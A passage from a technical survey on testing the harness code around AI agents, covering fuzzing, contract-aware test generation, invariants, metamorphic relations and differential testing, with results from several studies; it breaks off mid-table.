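The same standards apply to claims that a fuzzer is good at finding harness bugs. For harnesses, it is especially important to test whether coverage guidance finds more than simply generating many well-formed inputs at random. Vikram tested this on seven Java libraries, using input generators written by an AI coding agent and by people. The agent's generators reached more branches than the human-written ones on six libraries, significantly so on four. Adding coverage guidance to the agent's generators typically improved coverage by less than 3%, which was not statistically significant, but it significantly helped the human-written generators.

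Vikram's experiments measured coverage of parsers, compilers and similar code that processes one input at a time, but a harness also has to handle long exchanges in which each message depends on earlier ones. Even so, the results suggest starting with plain random sampling from a good generator of model replies, then adding coverage guidance if it reaches code that the generator alone does not.

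## Generating inputs that reach deep harness code

Much of the code that can distort a score runs only after an input has passed several checks. Suppose an engineer wants to test how a harness handles an edit that fails late in the auth.ts session. The model's reply must parse, name a tool that exists and supply arguments that fit the tool's schema, and every earlier call in the conversation must have a result. If any of these conditions isn't met, the test runs the code that rejects bad input and never reaches the code that handles a failed edit.

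### Rejected inputs and false alarms

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) applies structure-aware mutation to agents' tools. Its fuzzer turns bytes from Atheris into arguments that fit each tool's schema, because the software in front of the tool would often reject a randomly altered call.

Invalid inputs also cause false alarms. A Python framework usually responds to a bad input with an ordinary exception such as a ValueError, and a bug in the framework can raise the same exception. In *LogicHunter*, Long, Zhao and Wang (2026) measured the effect on LangChain, CrewAI and LlamaIndex (a framework for connecting models to data). They ran their own test generator and four older ones, merged failures that seemed to have the same cause, and discarded exceptions from the test's own code. The results for LangChain include two older fuzzers that use language models to write test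 programs.

| Generator | Tests | Failed tests | Distinct failures | Left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzz4All | 37,290 | 26,416 | 18,521 | 8 |
| TitanFuzz | 39,435 | 26,152 | 24,300 | 352 |
| LogicHunter | 20,605 | 5,401 | 3,153 | 1,557 |

The last column makes LogicHunter look somewhat better than it is, because the filter keeps every failed assertion and LogicHunter's tests contain assertions about what the framework should do. Even so, the filter kept 506 failures from the four older tools across the three frameworks, and only one was a real bug.

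Better inputs reduce the noise but don't eliminate it. Two developers examined 1,000 distinct failures from the raw output of LogicHunter's generator and judged 28 to be bugs, so an engineer who read every failure would go through about 36 for each bug. The filter would reduce that to about 17.

These counts depend on what qualifies as a bug. Long and colleagues put exceptions on undocumented inputs in a separate category, "robustness", and do not count them as bugs. That is reasonable for a library, whose users are programmers who can read the documentation and correct their code, but less so for harness code that receives a model's replies. A reply may be an undocumented input, and the exception may end the run during a benchmark.

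### What a harness contract adds

Whether a failure matters depends on whether its input could occur in a real run. A model can write anything, so a harness has to cope with any reply. Functions deeper inside the harness receive only what other functions pass to them, and the harness contract describes those limits. Xiong and colleagues describe a generated test that failed after passing an IP address in square brackets to a helper function. The function's caller always supplies a normalised host name, so this failure could not occur in a real run.

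Much of a harness's contract is implicit in its code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools, is an exception because its rules are public. Some rules apply to single messages, such as the requirement that a field called "costPriority" be a number from 0 to 1. Others apply to the whole session. Each side begins by declaring what it supports, and if a client declares support for forms but not web links, the server must not send a request for the client's user to open a link. A message that breaks this rule can still be well formed, so a test has to recreate the start of the session to detect the fault.

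In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the official Python and TypeScript libraries for MCP against the published rules. A program compared the formal schema with the checks in each library, while a language model looked for rules in the written documentation that the code did not enforce. They confirmed 13 gaps in the Python library and 19 in the TypeScript one. For example, the Python library accepted an out-of-range costPriority of 1001. Of the 32 gaps, 27 concerned message structure, and short test programs reproduced all 27.

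Both libraries had passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's official test suite, which sends requests to a running server and observes the responses. Sun and colleagues point out that such a suite may miss a gap because its own client library won't let it build the invalid message that would expose the gap. The gaps also spread to public servers, and all 32 that completed a connection accepted two malformed fields. Most of these gaps let bad data in, so they are more likely to affect a benchmark score indirectly than to make a correct call fail.

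The method suggests starting each test from a valid session and breaking one rule at a time. The input then gets past the unrelated checks, and if the harness accepts it, the engineer knows which rule the harness failed to enforce.

### How HarnessTester writes a test

Xiong and colleagues designed HarnessTester to satisfy implicit contracts as well. It uses a language model, GPT-5-mini in their experiments, to write tests in a repeated cycle:

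1. **Choose uncovered code.** HarnessTester identifies the LLM-dependent code that the project's existing tests do not run and picks part of it as the target.
2. **Retrieve the relevant definitions.** The model can request the source code of a class or function by giving its file and name. If the target needs an object of type `Action`, an import line shows which file defines it, and the definition shows which fields the object must have.
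3. **Write a test with valid fixtures.** Fixtures are the prepared objects and surroundings that a test needs, such as a scripted reply or a conversation history. Instructions in the prompt tell the model to keep the data types that the harness uses, build any history the target requires, and put each stand-in where the harness will actually call it. They also discourage minor variations on behaviour that other tests already cover.
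4. **Run the test and refine it.** The model revises the test and continues with code that remains uncovered.

HarnessTester uses coverage-driven test generation, not mutation-based fuzzing. It starts from code that no test has reached and prompts a model to write a program that reaches it. It tries far fewer inputs than a fuzzer like AFL, but each is more likely to be valid. Its tests also contain assertions, so they can detect silent errors. But an assertion reflects only the model's interpretation of what the code should do, and a wrong interpretation causes a false alarm.

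After two hours of test generation per project, coverage of LLM-dependent code had risen by an average of 25.8 percentage points for lines and 25.4 for branches. When Xiong and colleagues removed the contract instructions and the retrieval of definitions, the average gains were about half as large. Contract support also helped test the conditions that coordinate an agent's overall work, which existing tests had mostly missed. Of those sampled, 22.5% went from having no tests to having every outcome tested.

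Better coverage did not always greatly improve the detection of artificial faults. The mutation score rose by 43 points for SWE-agent but by only 0.39 for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is so large that its score is based on 46,967 artificial faults, and two hours of new tests caught only 185 more of them.

### Bugs that HarnessTester found

To test HarnessTester on real faults, Xiong and colleagues collected 250 bugs that developers had already fixed in the ten agents. They chose bugs whose fixes changed LLM-dependent code and which no existing test could expose. A method counted as finding a bug if its test failed on the old version and passed on the fixed one, and manual review confirmed that it had detected the fault the developers fixed. The comparison included the best general-purpose test generator for each language, CoverUp for Python and Qodo Cover for TypeScript.

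| | HarnessTester | Without contract support | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found, out of 250 | 43 | 15 | 2 |
| False positives | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Model cost | $77.58 | $64.92 | $21.68 |
| Cost per bug found | $1.80 | $4.33 | $10.84 |

The difference between 43 and 15 is good evidence that contract support matters, since the same system produced both results. The absolute result is weaker than it looks, because every method was told which functions or classes the developers' fix had changed, though not what was wrong with them. Even with that hint, which an engineer searching a whole harness would not have, HarnessTester missed 83% of the bugs.

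The false-positive count is also optimistic, because it includes only tests that failed on the old version and passed on the fixed one. A test with a mistaken assertion would often fail on both versions, so the procedure would discard it. Engineers looking for unknown bugs have no fixed version, so they would have to examine those failures themselves. In one of the seven false positives, the test left out a required field of a tool call and expected the harness to supply the missing value in an undocumented way.

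Xiong and colleagues then looked for bugs in current releases. They selected 100 functions from each of 11 codebases (OpenHands had split into two) and inspected every failure by hand. They found 122 bugs, 88 of them new. Of the new bugs, 11 were in Roo Code, whose repository no longer accepted reports. Developers confirmed 69 of the other 77 and had fixed or were fixing 64.

The model calls for this search cost $81.64, or about 67 cents per bug. Reading the failures was probably a larger burden, but Xiong and colleagues do not say how many failures turned out not to be bugs. They also did not test whether any of the 122 bugs had changed a benchmark score.

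One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Browser Use saves a history of the agent's actions and is supposed to replace passwords and other secrets with placeholders first. The function that does this for lists looked roughly like this:

```python
def redact_list(values, secrets):
    return [
        mask(v, secrets) if isinstance(v, str)
        else redact_dict(v, secrets) if isinstance(v, dict)
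        else v          # a list inside a list is returned unchanged
        for v in values
    ]
```

The function masks secrets in text and passes dictionaries to another function, but leaves other values unchanged. If an action contains a table stored as a list of rows, each row is itself a list, so the function doesn't change it and any secret in the table ends up in the saved file. HarnessTester's test used the table `[["token-123"]]`, where "token-123" was a made-up credential, and found the credential in the saved file.

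To reach the bug, the test had to define an action whose schema allowed nested lists, put the action inside a valid model output, add that output to a valid history and tell Browser Use which text was secret. Neither CoverUp nor the version of HarnessTester without contract support found the bug. The developers fixed it by making the function process lists at any depth.

The bug leaks a credential and would not normally lower a score. Like the lost call in the example parser, it raised no exception. Even tests with full coverage could have missed it, because a harmless list of numbers reaches the same final branch.

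### How close existing fuzzers come

LogicHunter is closer to conventional fuzzing than HarnessTester is. For each public function in a framework, a model writes a short working program, using the function's declared types and examples from real projects. A model then mutates that program, for instance by choosing extreme values or changing the order of calls, and adds assertions about the expected result. Programs for more complex functions get more mutations. Unlike AFL, LogicHunter does not use coverage to decide which programs to keep.

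To filter out false alarms, a language-model agent investigates each remaining failure by reading the source code and documentation and running small experiments. LogicHunter reports a bug only if four separate investigations agree. On the 1,000 labelled failures, about 91% of the reported bugs were real, and the agent recognised 72% of the real bugs. Of 31 bugs that developers had found and fixed in ordinary use, it recognised 61%. The caution that prevents false alarms also makes the agent dismiss many real faults.

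LogicHunter found 40 previously unknown bugs, of which developers confirmed 30 and fixed 26. Thirty-two of the 40 were silent errors. In LlamaIndex, for example, a store of facts was meant to ignore duplicates, but it saved each fact as one Python type and searched for it as another, so it never found a match and kept every copy. Fourteen bugs affected connections to models and other services, and four affected the parsing of tool calls or outputs. The older fuzzers reported no bugs, partly because they look for hard crashes, which almost never happen in pure Python code.

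Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suited to bugs that involve several functions or the state of an outside system. Many of the harness faults described earlier are bugs of this kind, such as a compaction step that removes a tool result but keeps the matching tool call.

Mutation-based fuzzing has also found faults in the serving layer. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) presents GRIEF, which mutates whole sequences of requests, varying how many arrive together and how long their prompts are. It found that SGLang, an open-source serving program, could crash while handling several LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model). The requests were ordinary, and replaying them crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. The crash depends on several requests arriving together, so a fuzzer that varied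 only the content of a single request could not have found it.

Security fuzzers for tools, such as the one by Ananto and colleagues, look for dangerous effects that a crash oracle would miss, like access to forbidden files.

No published work appears to have combined mutating a model's replies, running them through a complete agent loop and using coverage to guide the search, and no one appears to have fuzzed an evaluation harness this way. The results for frameworks, tools and serving programs make it plausible that such a fuzzer would find bugs, but they don't show how many or whether it would outperform HarnessTester.

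### Testing tool descriptions with ToolFuzz

A poor tool description can mislead the model even when the harness passes every message correctly. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LangChain's tool for searching PubMed, a database of medical papers. A user asked for papers on cancer and RNA technology from 2020. The model sent the query "cancer RNA technology 2020", and the tool returned a paper from 2024. PubMed has its own syntax for dates, but the tool's description did not mention it. Once the description included the syntax, the model wrote a correct query and received a paper from November 2020.

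ToolFuzz generates user requests, not tool calls or model replies, and sends them to an agent that has the tool being tested. It has separate procedures for finding runtime errors and wrong answers.

To find runtime errors, ToolFuzz generates argument values that may break the tool and has a language model write natural requests that would lead an agent to pass those values. It then runs the agent on each request and records any error the tool raises. This confirms that an ordinary request can trigger the error, whereas fuzzing the tool directly might find failures that no model would cause.

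Wrong answers are harder to detect because the tool returns normally. ToolFuzz creates a request with gaps for details such as a venue and a city, then fills them with synonyms, such as "libraries" and "public libraries" or "SF" and "San Francisco". Requests with the same meaning should lead to the same tool call and the same answer. ToolFuzz applies three checks to each group:

- Did the agent pass the same arguments to the tool each time?
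- Did it give the same answer each time?
- Does its answer resemble the one a language model gives most often when asked directly?

For the last check, another model rates the similarity from 1 to 10, with 5 as the threshold. ToolFuzz reports a fault only when all three checks fail. A single check would be unreliable, since a search tool can correctly return different results a minute apart. But the combined rule misses faults where a poor description leads the agent to make the same mistake every time, because the first two checks pass.

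Milev and colleagues tested ToolFuzz on 32 LangChain tools that need no access key and 35 tools they wrote themselves, 33 for runtime errors and two for wrong answers. As baselines, they asked GPT-4o to write requests that would make a tool fail, giving it the tool's name and description with or without its source code.

| | Description only | Description and source code | ToolFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
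| Requests tried for runtime errors | 28,824 | 20,440 | 3,297 |
| Distinct runtime errors | 38 | 42 | 41 |
| Requests tried for wrong answers | 7,308 | 9,701 | 2,521 |
| Requests reported as faulty | 124 | 178 | 1,156 |
| Confirmed by hand | 11 | 15 | 622 |

ToolFuzz found about as many distinct runtime errors as the baselines with a sixth to a ninth of the requests. Its advantage was much larger for wrong answers, though 534 of its 1,156 reports (46%) were false alarms, compared with about 91% for the baselines. The 622 confirmed requests represent fewer than 622 separate faults, because one missing detail in a description can cause wrong answers to many requests.

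The baselines were a weak test of what a language model could do, because the model judging their answers was given only the request and the agent's reply, while ToolFuzz's judge also had an expected answer. Part of ToolFuzz's advantage may therefore come from its better oracle rather than from how it generates requests.

Milev and colleagues also measured whether better descriptions improved task success. They had a model rewrite the descriptions using the faulty requests, then compared these rewrites with ones made without the requests. An agent using GPT-4o-mini attempted tasks from two new benchmarks, one on managing files and one on using GitHub.

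| Tools | Original description | Best rewrite without ToolFuzz | Rewrite with ToolFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 21.5% | 25.4% | 30.4% |
| File management tools | 22.2% | 31.9% | 33.4% |
| GitHub tools | 62.6% | 64.5% | 68.8% |

Changing only the descriptions raised success by 6 to 11 percentage points, so a benchmark with poor tool descriptions can noticeably understate what a model can do. For the file management tools, most of the gain came from rewriting the descriptions even without ToolFuzz's examples, which added only 1.5 points there and between 4 and 5 points for the other two. The GitHub benchmark has 54 tasks, and only some were in the test set, so its result is especially uncertain. Milev and colleagues designed both benchmarks to depend on precise tool use, so the effect may be smaller on tasks that mainly require planning or programming.

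Later work suggests that the problem is widespread. Ananto and colleagues ran ToolFuzz on 273 MCP servers to compare it with their own fuzzer. ToolFuzz reported runtime errors or wrong answers for 237 tools on 92 of the servers, though the team did not check the reported wrong answers by hand. *From REST to MCP* (2025) cites a study of 856 tools in which 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one flaw and 56% did not clearly state the tool's purpose. A flawed description doesn't necessarily make an agent fail, so these percentages are not failure rates.

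Researchers have since focused on improving tool descriptions. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) examines how the information in tool documentation affects agents' success across 14 datasets and proposes a way to adapt the documentation to the agent. *SPRING-5* (2026) evaluates the efficiency of repairs to tool documentation.

As with a change of edit tool, scores from before and after such a repair are not directly comparable.

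### Reproducible bugs for testing a fuzzer

Developers used to have few harnesses with known bugs on which to test a fuzzer. An earlier collection, AgentIssue-Bench, contained 43 reproducible bugs in agents, and reproducing them took about 150 hours.

*AGENTBUG-SMITH* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) automated most of that work. The system searches public agent projects for bug reports with a merged fix and uses a language model to select those that concern the harness. It then builds a container for the old version of the project and writes a test that must fail before the fix and pass after it. The test may replace the model and the network with stand-ins, but it must run the real harness code.

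The system reproduced 20% to 28% of the bugs in 225 reports, depending on the language model, at $0.56 to $2.44 per report. The best result from a tool designed for general software was 13.8%. With the three models combined, the system reproduced 75 different bugs, and manual inspection showed that 74 of the tests captured the reported fault. It also reproduced bugs that developers had fixed without adding a test, which neither of the two general tools did.

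The resulting benchmark, Live-Harness-Bench, contains 200 reproducible bugs, and its creators can keep adding more. Tool registries and the code that carries out actions account for 31.5% of the bugs, and context and memory management for another 30.5%. A developer could run a fuzzer on the old version of each project, without revealing where the bug is, and count how many bugs it finds. This would be a harder and more realistic test than the 250 bugs used to test HarnessTester.

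The benchmark probably favours bugs that are easy to find. A user had to notice each one, which excludes many silent errors, and the system had to reproduce it, which it failed to do for most reports. A fuzzer's success rate on these bugs would therefore probably overstate its success on the faults that matter most for evaluations.

Attempts to fix these bugs also show why testing should continue after a repair. Cheng and colleagues asked three coding agents to fix them using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model well behind today's best. The most successful agent, mini-SWE-agent, produced code that passed the test for 19.5% of the bugs, but manual review found a correct fix for only 9%, so more than half of the repairs that passed didn't properly fix the harness. After fixing a bug found by fuzzing, an engineer should therefore run the fuzzer again on the repaired code, starting from the input that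 exposed the bug and trying variations of it.

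## Invariants that expose silent errors

A user of Google's AI developer forum searched the transcripts of four agent sessions for failed file edits. The user's post, *The replace_file_content tool corrupts the conversation*, lists 12 distinct errors that caused crashes and one case in which the tool returned success but left a damaged file. Like the bug reports described earlier, the post omits silent faults that nobody noticed.

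The oracle problem in software testing is the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides a test into an input, a program, an output and an oracle, and describes the first three as usually easy to set up. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) uses the term "implicit oracle" for one that detects obvious faults such as crashes. Such an oracle misses a shortened test log or a result attached to the wrong call, because neither is an obvious fault.

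A full specification of the harness would show whether any given behaviour is correct, but few harnesses have one. The alternative is a partial oracle, which can check only some behaviour. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle can be both. An invariant is meant to be complete, so a correct harness should never break it, but a faulty one may still satisfy it.

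### Four checks for every run

| Invariant | What the test does | A fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Every call has exactly one result, with its own identifier | Puts several calls in one reply and matches the results to them | The harness drops one of two results from the same tool |
| Every result is non-empty and bounded, and the full output stays retrievable | Runs stand-in tools that print nothing, a little and far too much | A 30,000-character output loses its last third |
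| Every turn has exactly one recorded end reason | Ends a turn in every way the code allows | The record does not distinguish a crash from a normal finish |
| Text written through a tool reads back unchanged | Writes generated text, then reads the file's bytes | An edit tool saves accented text in the wrong encoding |

The stand-in tools should return something unique to each call, such as a random word from its arguments, so that the check on the rule about calls can detect swapped results. Counting results would miss a swap between two parallel calls, because each identifier would still appear exactly once. Joshi describes how such mix-ups can arise when code keeps open calls in a first-in, first-out list, because it closes the wrong call if the second one finishes first. Calls that don't finish normally also need a result. Joshi's harness has 21 ways for a call to end, including a refusal,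 an interruption and a crash that leaves the outcome unknown.

The rule requires output to be non-empty, bounded and fully retrievable because each requirement catches different faults. Cursor's gap between 20,000 and 40,000 characters, described earlier, produced non-empty, bounded results, so only the retrievability requirement would have exposed it. A test can put a distinctive line near the end of a long output and check that the model can still fetch it.

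An evaluation needs end reasons to distinguish a wrong answer from a lost connection or an exhausted limit. The hard part is finding all the ways a turn can end. Joshi wrote a script that lists every exit in the turn function's code and found 62.

The forum post *Agent Write/StrReplace tools encode non-ASCII content as GBK on disk despite files.encoding=utf8* shows why the read-back test needs varied text. Cursor's edit tools saved the user's non-ASCII text in GBK, a Chinese encoding, although every relevant setting specified UTF-8. Standard compilers then could not read the files. Edits containing only ASCII characters did no damage, so a test that used only ASCII would have passed. The test should also read the bytes directly, because a reading tool that used the same wrong encoding would return the original text and the test would miss the error.

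A run can also satisfy an invariant because the events it covers never happened. When a mismatch between template and parser hides every tool call, as in the Qwen experiment described earlier, the invariant that every call has one result holds trivially. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, call such checks vacuous. They found 47 of them in their own catalogue of agent loops, in code that had shipped and passed review. Tests should therefore also check that the expected events took place, for example that three tools ran when the scripted reply contains three calls.

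### Relations between runs

Sometimes nobody knows the right output, but it is clear how two outputs should relate. Chen, Cheung and Yiu give an example in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) of a program that finds the shortest path through a large network. Its answer is hard to check directly, but if every link works in both directions, the shortest path back must have the same length, so two different lengths reveal a fault. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation.

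For a harness, a useful relation is that a tool's output should lead to the same outcome however it is divided into chunks on arrival:

```
output = "résumé.txt" encoded as UTF-8        # 12 bytes
whole  = run_harness(script, chunks=[output])
for cut in 1 to 11:
    parts = [output[:cut], output[cut:]]
    split = run_harness(script, chunks=parts)
    assert split.messages == whole.messages
```

Here `script` holds the scripted model's replies, and clocks and identifiers have fixed values. A harness that decodes each chunk separately fails at two of the 11 cuts, after the second and seventh bytes, because those cuts split an é. The test doesn't need the correct text, so a fuzzer can try any output and any cuts. However, a harness that always decodes with the same wrong single-byte encoding still passes, because it produces the same garbled name in every run.

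Other relations follow the same pattern. Consistently renaming the call identifiers should change nothing but the identifiers. If the harness stores results in the order of the calls, changing which of two parallel tools finishes first should not change the stored conversation.

These relations are easier to interpret on harness code than on a language model. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports roughly 560,000 metamorphic tests of three models and notes that the cause of a failure may lie in the model's parameters, where an engineer can't simply fix a line of code. A scripted model gives identical replies in both runs, so any difference must come from the harness or the test environment.

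A relation can also check the data that a tool returns. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, used one for databases that count records matching a set of conditions. If N is the count that the database reports, then for any conditions A and B

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

If the database ignores the filter for B, both terms on the left equal N(A), and the equation fails unless N(A) is zero. Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research APIs and found that 11 silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request, such as a misnamed filter. One API returned a count 691 times too large.

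They then built the check into a harness, which sent the extra queries itself. Without the check, seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of faulty runs on a benchmark with planted faults. A warning from the harness reduced this only to 70.1%, because the agents usually reported the suspect number anyway. Withholding the number reduced it to 1.7%, but mostly because the agents then answered that the count could not be determined. Correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. Benchmark developers could instead use the equation before an evaluation to find and repair faulty tools without changing what the agent sees.

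Checking the equation doesn't catch any fault that leaves it true, such as an API that doubles every count. On six fault types the team wrote after finishing the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

### Joshi's catalogue and self-assessment

Joshi's catalogue applies invariants to a whole harness. It covers 30 design decisions about turns, failures, the text sent to the model, saved state, permissions and the display. For each decision, Joshi gives the options and their drawbacks, an invariant, the unusual cases that break it and a test. Of the 83 separate claims in the invariants, 56 had passed a test in Joshi's own harness, Crewroom. Joshi believed another 12 were true but had not fully tested them, and the other 15 were unresolved or false.

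Joshi also groups the failures into six classes by cause, so that an engineer who finds one bug can look for similar ones:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Cheapest way to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | Two components interpret the same thing differently | Give both the same generated inputs |
| Unlisted path | A rule misses an exit, tool or mode that nobody listed | Generate the list from the code and test every entry |
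| Untrue text | The harness tells the model or user something false | Check the exact text for each cause |
| Loose state | Copies of a counter, clock or identifier disagree, or one does not reset | Use a fake clock, count requests and restart the harness |
| Borrowed authority | A file or another agent acts with rights the user never gave it | Plant a file that tries to gain rights |
| Blind test | A test cannot fail or never runs | Plant changes and count the tests that ran |

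Joshi presents these classes as an aid to reading, not a proven taxonomy. Several faults described earlier fit them well. For example, the template and parser that expected different formats were a case of two readers, and the "timed out" message for a command that was still running was a case of untrue text.

The tests use a scripted model for each API format and a fake clock, so that minutes of retries take milliseconds. Joshi records everything observable in each scenario, including requests, saved messages and exit codes. After a code change that should not affect behaviour, the new recording must match the old one byte for byte. The test set includes 150 failure scenarios and takes about four minutes to run. Comparing recordings can detect changes in behaviour, but if the harness was already wrong when Joshi made the original recording, the test will preserve the error. Invariants avoid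 this weakness because they do not use the harness's past behaviour as the standard.

Joshi then assessed Crewroom against a checklist with one item per decision. Of the 30 items, 11 held, 14 failed and 5 were untested. A single counterexample was enough to fail an item, and the 14 failures came from 12 distinct observations.

Some of these failures could distort a benchmark. When a model's reply cut off without a finish signal, Crewroom saved the fragment as a complete answer and exited with a success code. It reported a model's refusal as an empty reply and asked the model again. Its instructions mentioned two tools that were missing from the request's tool list, although both could load on demand.

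The core rules for end reasons and tool results had both passed their tests before the assessment, but both checklist items failed in the new runs. The end-reason item failed on the unfinished reply, and the tool-result item failed on the command that kept running past its timeout. The earlier passes meant only that Joshi had found no counterexample in the cases tried.

The evidence comes from one author and one harness. Joshi built Crewroom, wrote the checklist and scored it, with no second rater. Crewroom is private, and Joshi has not published the test programs. Most scenarios ran once, with no user present and through a connection other than Crewroom's main one. The 14 failures therefore don't show how often other harnesses fail. They are more believable than the 11 passes, because a developer has little reason to invent faults in their own product.

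### Showing that a test can fail

A test that always passes gives the same result as a working test run on correct code. *vtcode-core 0.104.1*, part of a coding agent, contains a test function that checks nothing and only prints a list of edge cases its developers should test, beginning with characters split across buffer boundaries.

An engineer can check whether a test works by applying the idea behind the mutation score by hand, planting one small mistake in a throwaway copy of the harness and seeing whether at least one test fails. For the chunking test, the mistake could be decoding each chunk separately. If the test still passes, its sample text may contain only plain English characters, or the stand-in tool may be sending everything at once.

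When Joshi swapped the order of two parallel results, 20 recorded scenarios failed. Changing a retry limit from four to three also caused a failure. But even sensitive tests catch errors only when someone runs them. Crewroom's engine can run in two ways, and the default test run covered only one, so 32 recordings and six test files for the other had been failing unnoticed.

Planted faults show only that a test can detect faults like them. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their vacuous checks, the checks caught all 209 faults in a set that had also guided the repairs. The researchers then planted new kinds of faults without changing the checks, which missed 23.3% of the new faults.

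### When a check rejects correct behaviour

An invariant can also be stricter than the harness's intended behavior. For example, a test that requires every tool result to match exactly what the tool printed would fail whenever the harness shortened a long output as designed, or replaced an empty one with "(completed with no output)". A fuzzer would produce thousands of such failures within minutes, and an engineer could easily miss a real bug among them.

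The size limit is a design choice, so the invariant has to include it. A better version requires output within the limit to arrive unchanged, and longer output to arrive as a preview with a notice and a working path to the full text. Joshi likewise separates the options, which developers can choose between, from the invariant, which should hold for every option. For example, a harness may kill a command at its time limit or let it continue in the background, but what it reports to the model must be true in either case. The read-back rule must also allow for line-ending conversion if an edit tool's documentation describes it.

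Coding agents often write checks that are too strict. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 291 tasks, each with one written requirement and code that satisfied it, and asked them to write checks for the requirement. The researchers ran these checks on the correct code, on a version that broke the requirement, and on versions that differed only in ways the requirement allowed. The checks caught the violation in 65% to 82% of tasks, but rejected acceptable code in 15% to 27%.

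The agents tended to copy the behaviour of the code they had seen. Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 of the tasks but showed the agents the faulty version. The share of tasks in which the checks rejected the correct code rose from 0–15%, depending on the agent, to 12–41%. An engineer who asks an agent to derive invariants from a harness's source code therefore risks getting invariants that treat existing bugs as correct behaviour. The harness's documentation and the API's published rules are safer sources, though they can contain errors too.

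Even a check based on an exact equation can raise a false alarm if its assumptions don't hold. Suppose a database holds 100 samples, of which 40 are human, 50 are not and 10 have no species recorded. If the database leaves blank entries out of both filtered counts, the counts add up to 90, and the check by Dip and colleagues reports a fault even though the database is working as designed. Records added between two queries can cause the same false alarm. The team also used rules learned from earlier correct responses, such as the usual type of a field. Because these rules raise more false alarms, the harness just gave the agent a warning when one failed.

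People can also disagree about what correct behaviour is. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a program has a single true oracle, since one engineer's may differ from another's. Writing down the promised behaviour before testing at least reveals the disagreement before anyone has a bug report to defend.

A harness can satisfy every invariant and still work poorly for the model. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a harness with 628 tests that run without a real model, and acknowledges that these tests cannot distinguish a feature that helps the model from one that never activates. Similarly, a truncation rule could pass every check in this section and still remove a line the model needed.

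## Giving several implementations the same input

Differential testing needs only a second program meant to do the same job, whereas an engineer writing an invariant has to know in advance what the harness must do. If two harnesses receive the same model reply and only one runs a command, at least one is worth investigating, even if the correct behavior isn't documented.

In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) described the method after using it on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. It is hard to predict what a long, randomly generated C program should print, but it should print the same thing whichever compiler is used. McKeeman's system generated programs, ran each one through several compilers and compared the results.

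Input quality mattered, as it does in fuzzing. McKeeman distinguished seven levels, from random characters to programs that follow all the rules of C and print enough to make differences visible. Low-level inputs exposed some bugs, including a crash on a very long line, but they rarely got past a compiler's first stage.

Two compilers can also differ without either being wrong, because the C standard leaves some results open, such as the effect of shifting a number by more bits than it has. When outputs differed, the system ran the program again with added checks and discarded it if it had broken the standard. The test programs printed only a few significant digits to hide harmless rounding differences.

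The system sorted the remaining cases into crashes, endless loops, abnormal endings and differing outputs. It then minimised each program, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few, which sometimes took more than 10,000 compilations. A person examined what was left. The method exposed new compiler bugs every day that DIGITAL used it.

Giving several implementations the same input is particularly useful for software without a firm specification, which includes most harnesses. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) applies this method to programs that read pickle, Python's format for saving objects. It also cites an earlier fuzzer that found 497 discrepancies among four assemblers.

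### Replaying one script through several harnesses

A harness receives input from both the model and the tools, so a fair comparison has to hold both constant. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records every model call, tool call and routing decision in an agent's run. A developer can later replay the run, choosing which steps return their recorded output and which run live with new code.

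A recording can't test the code it replaces. Chawla and Koul planted 192 small faults in the safety checks of six tools. Tests that ran the tool live caught 51 of them, while tests that used recordings for every step caught none. Of the 141 faults the live tests missed, 110 could not have been caught with those recordings, because each recording contained only one input. A harness comparison should therefore replace the model and tools with recordings, run the whole harness live, and use a fuzzer to vary the recordings.

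McKeeman's procedure can be adapted to harnesses in six steps:

1. Write a script of model replies and tool outputs, including exit codes and the exact bytes each tool prints.
2. Translate the script into each harness's API format and tool names.
3. Replay it in each harness from the same starting files, with a fixed clock and stand-in tools.
4. Record the parsed call, the executed command, the next request to the model and the end reason.
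5. Normalise harmless differences, such as random identifiers, temporary folder names and the order of JSON fields.
6. Find the first remaining difference, then shorten the script while that difference persists.

The translation step can introduce its own errors, so the first script should be simple and valid. If the harnesses give different results for that script, the translation is the most likely cause.

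Normalising too much can hide real faults. If the test deletes call identifiers, it will miss cases where the harness has swapped two results. Renaming the identifiers in order of appearance removes the randomness but keeps each call linked to its result. A test that ignores differences in spacing will miss damaged indentation, which can make a later exact-replacement edit fail.

The test should stop at the first difference in what the model would see, because the script can't react to it. If one harness reports an error and another reports success, a real model would probably reply differently to each, so the rest of the script no longer represents a plausible run. As a related safeguard, Chronicle raises an error if a replay reaches a recorded step more or fewer times than the original run did, but it doesn't detect a change only in the order of steps with different names.

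Chronicle would need several additions before it could test harnesses thoroughly. It saves streamed replies only in assembled form, doesn't capture parallel tool calls, and can't yet re-raise recorded exceptions. Many of the faults described earlier involve these situations.

### One reply, three outcomes

Suppose the scripted model outputs a tool call to write a new version of auth.ts, but its reply reaches the length limit halfway through the file's contents. The three harnesses below are fictional, though their behaviour resembles cases described earlier.

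| What the test compares | Harness A | Harness B | Harness C |
|---|---|---|---|
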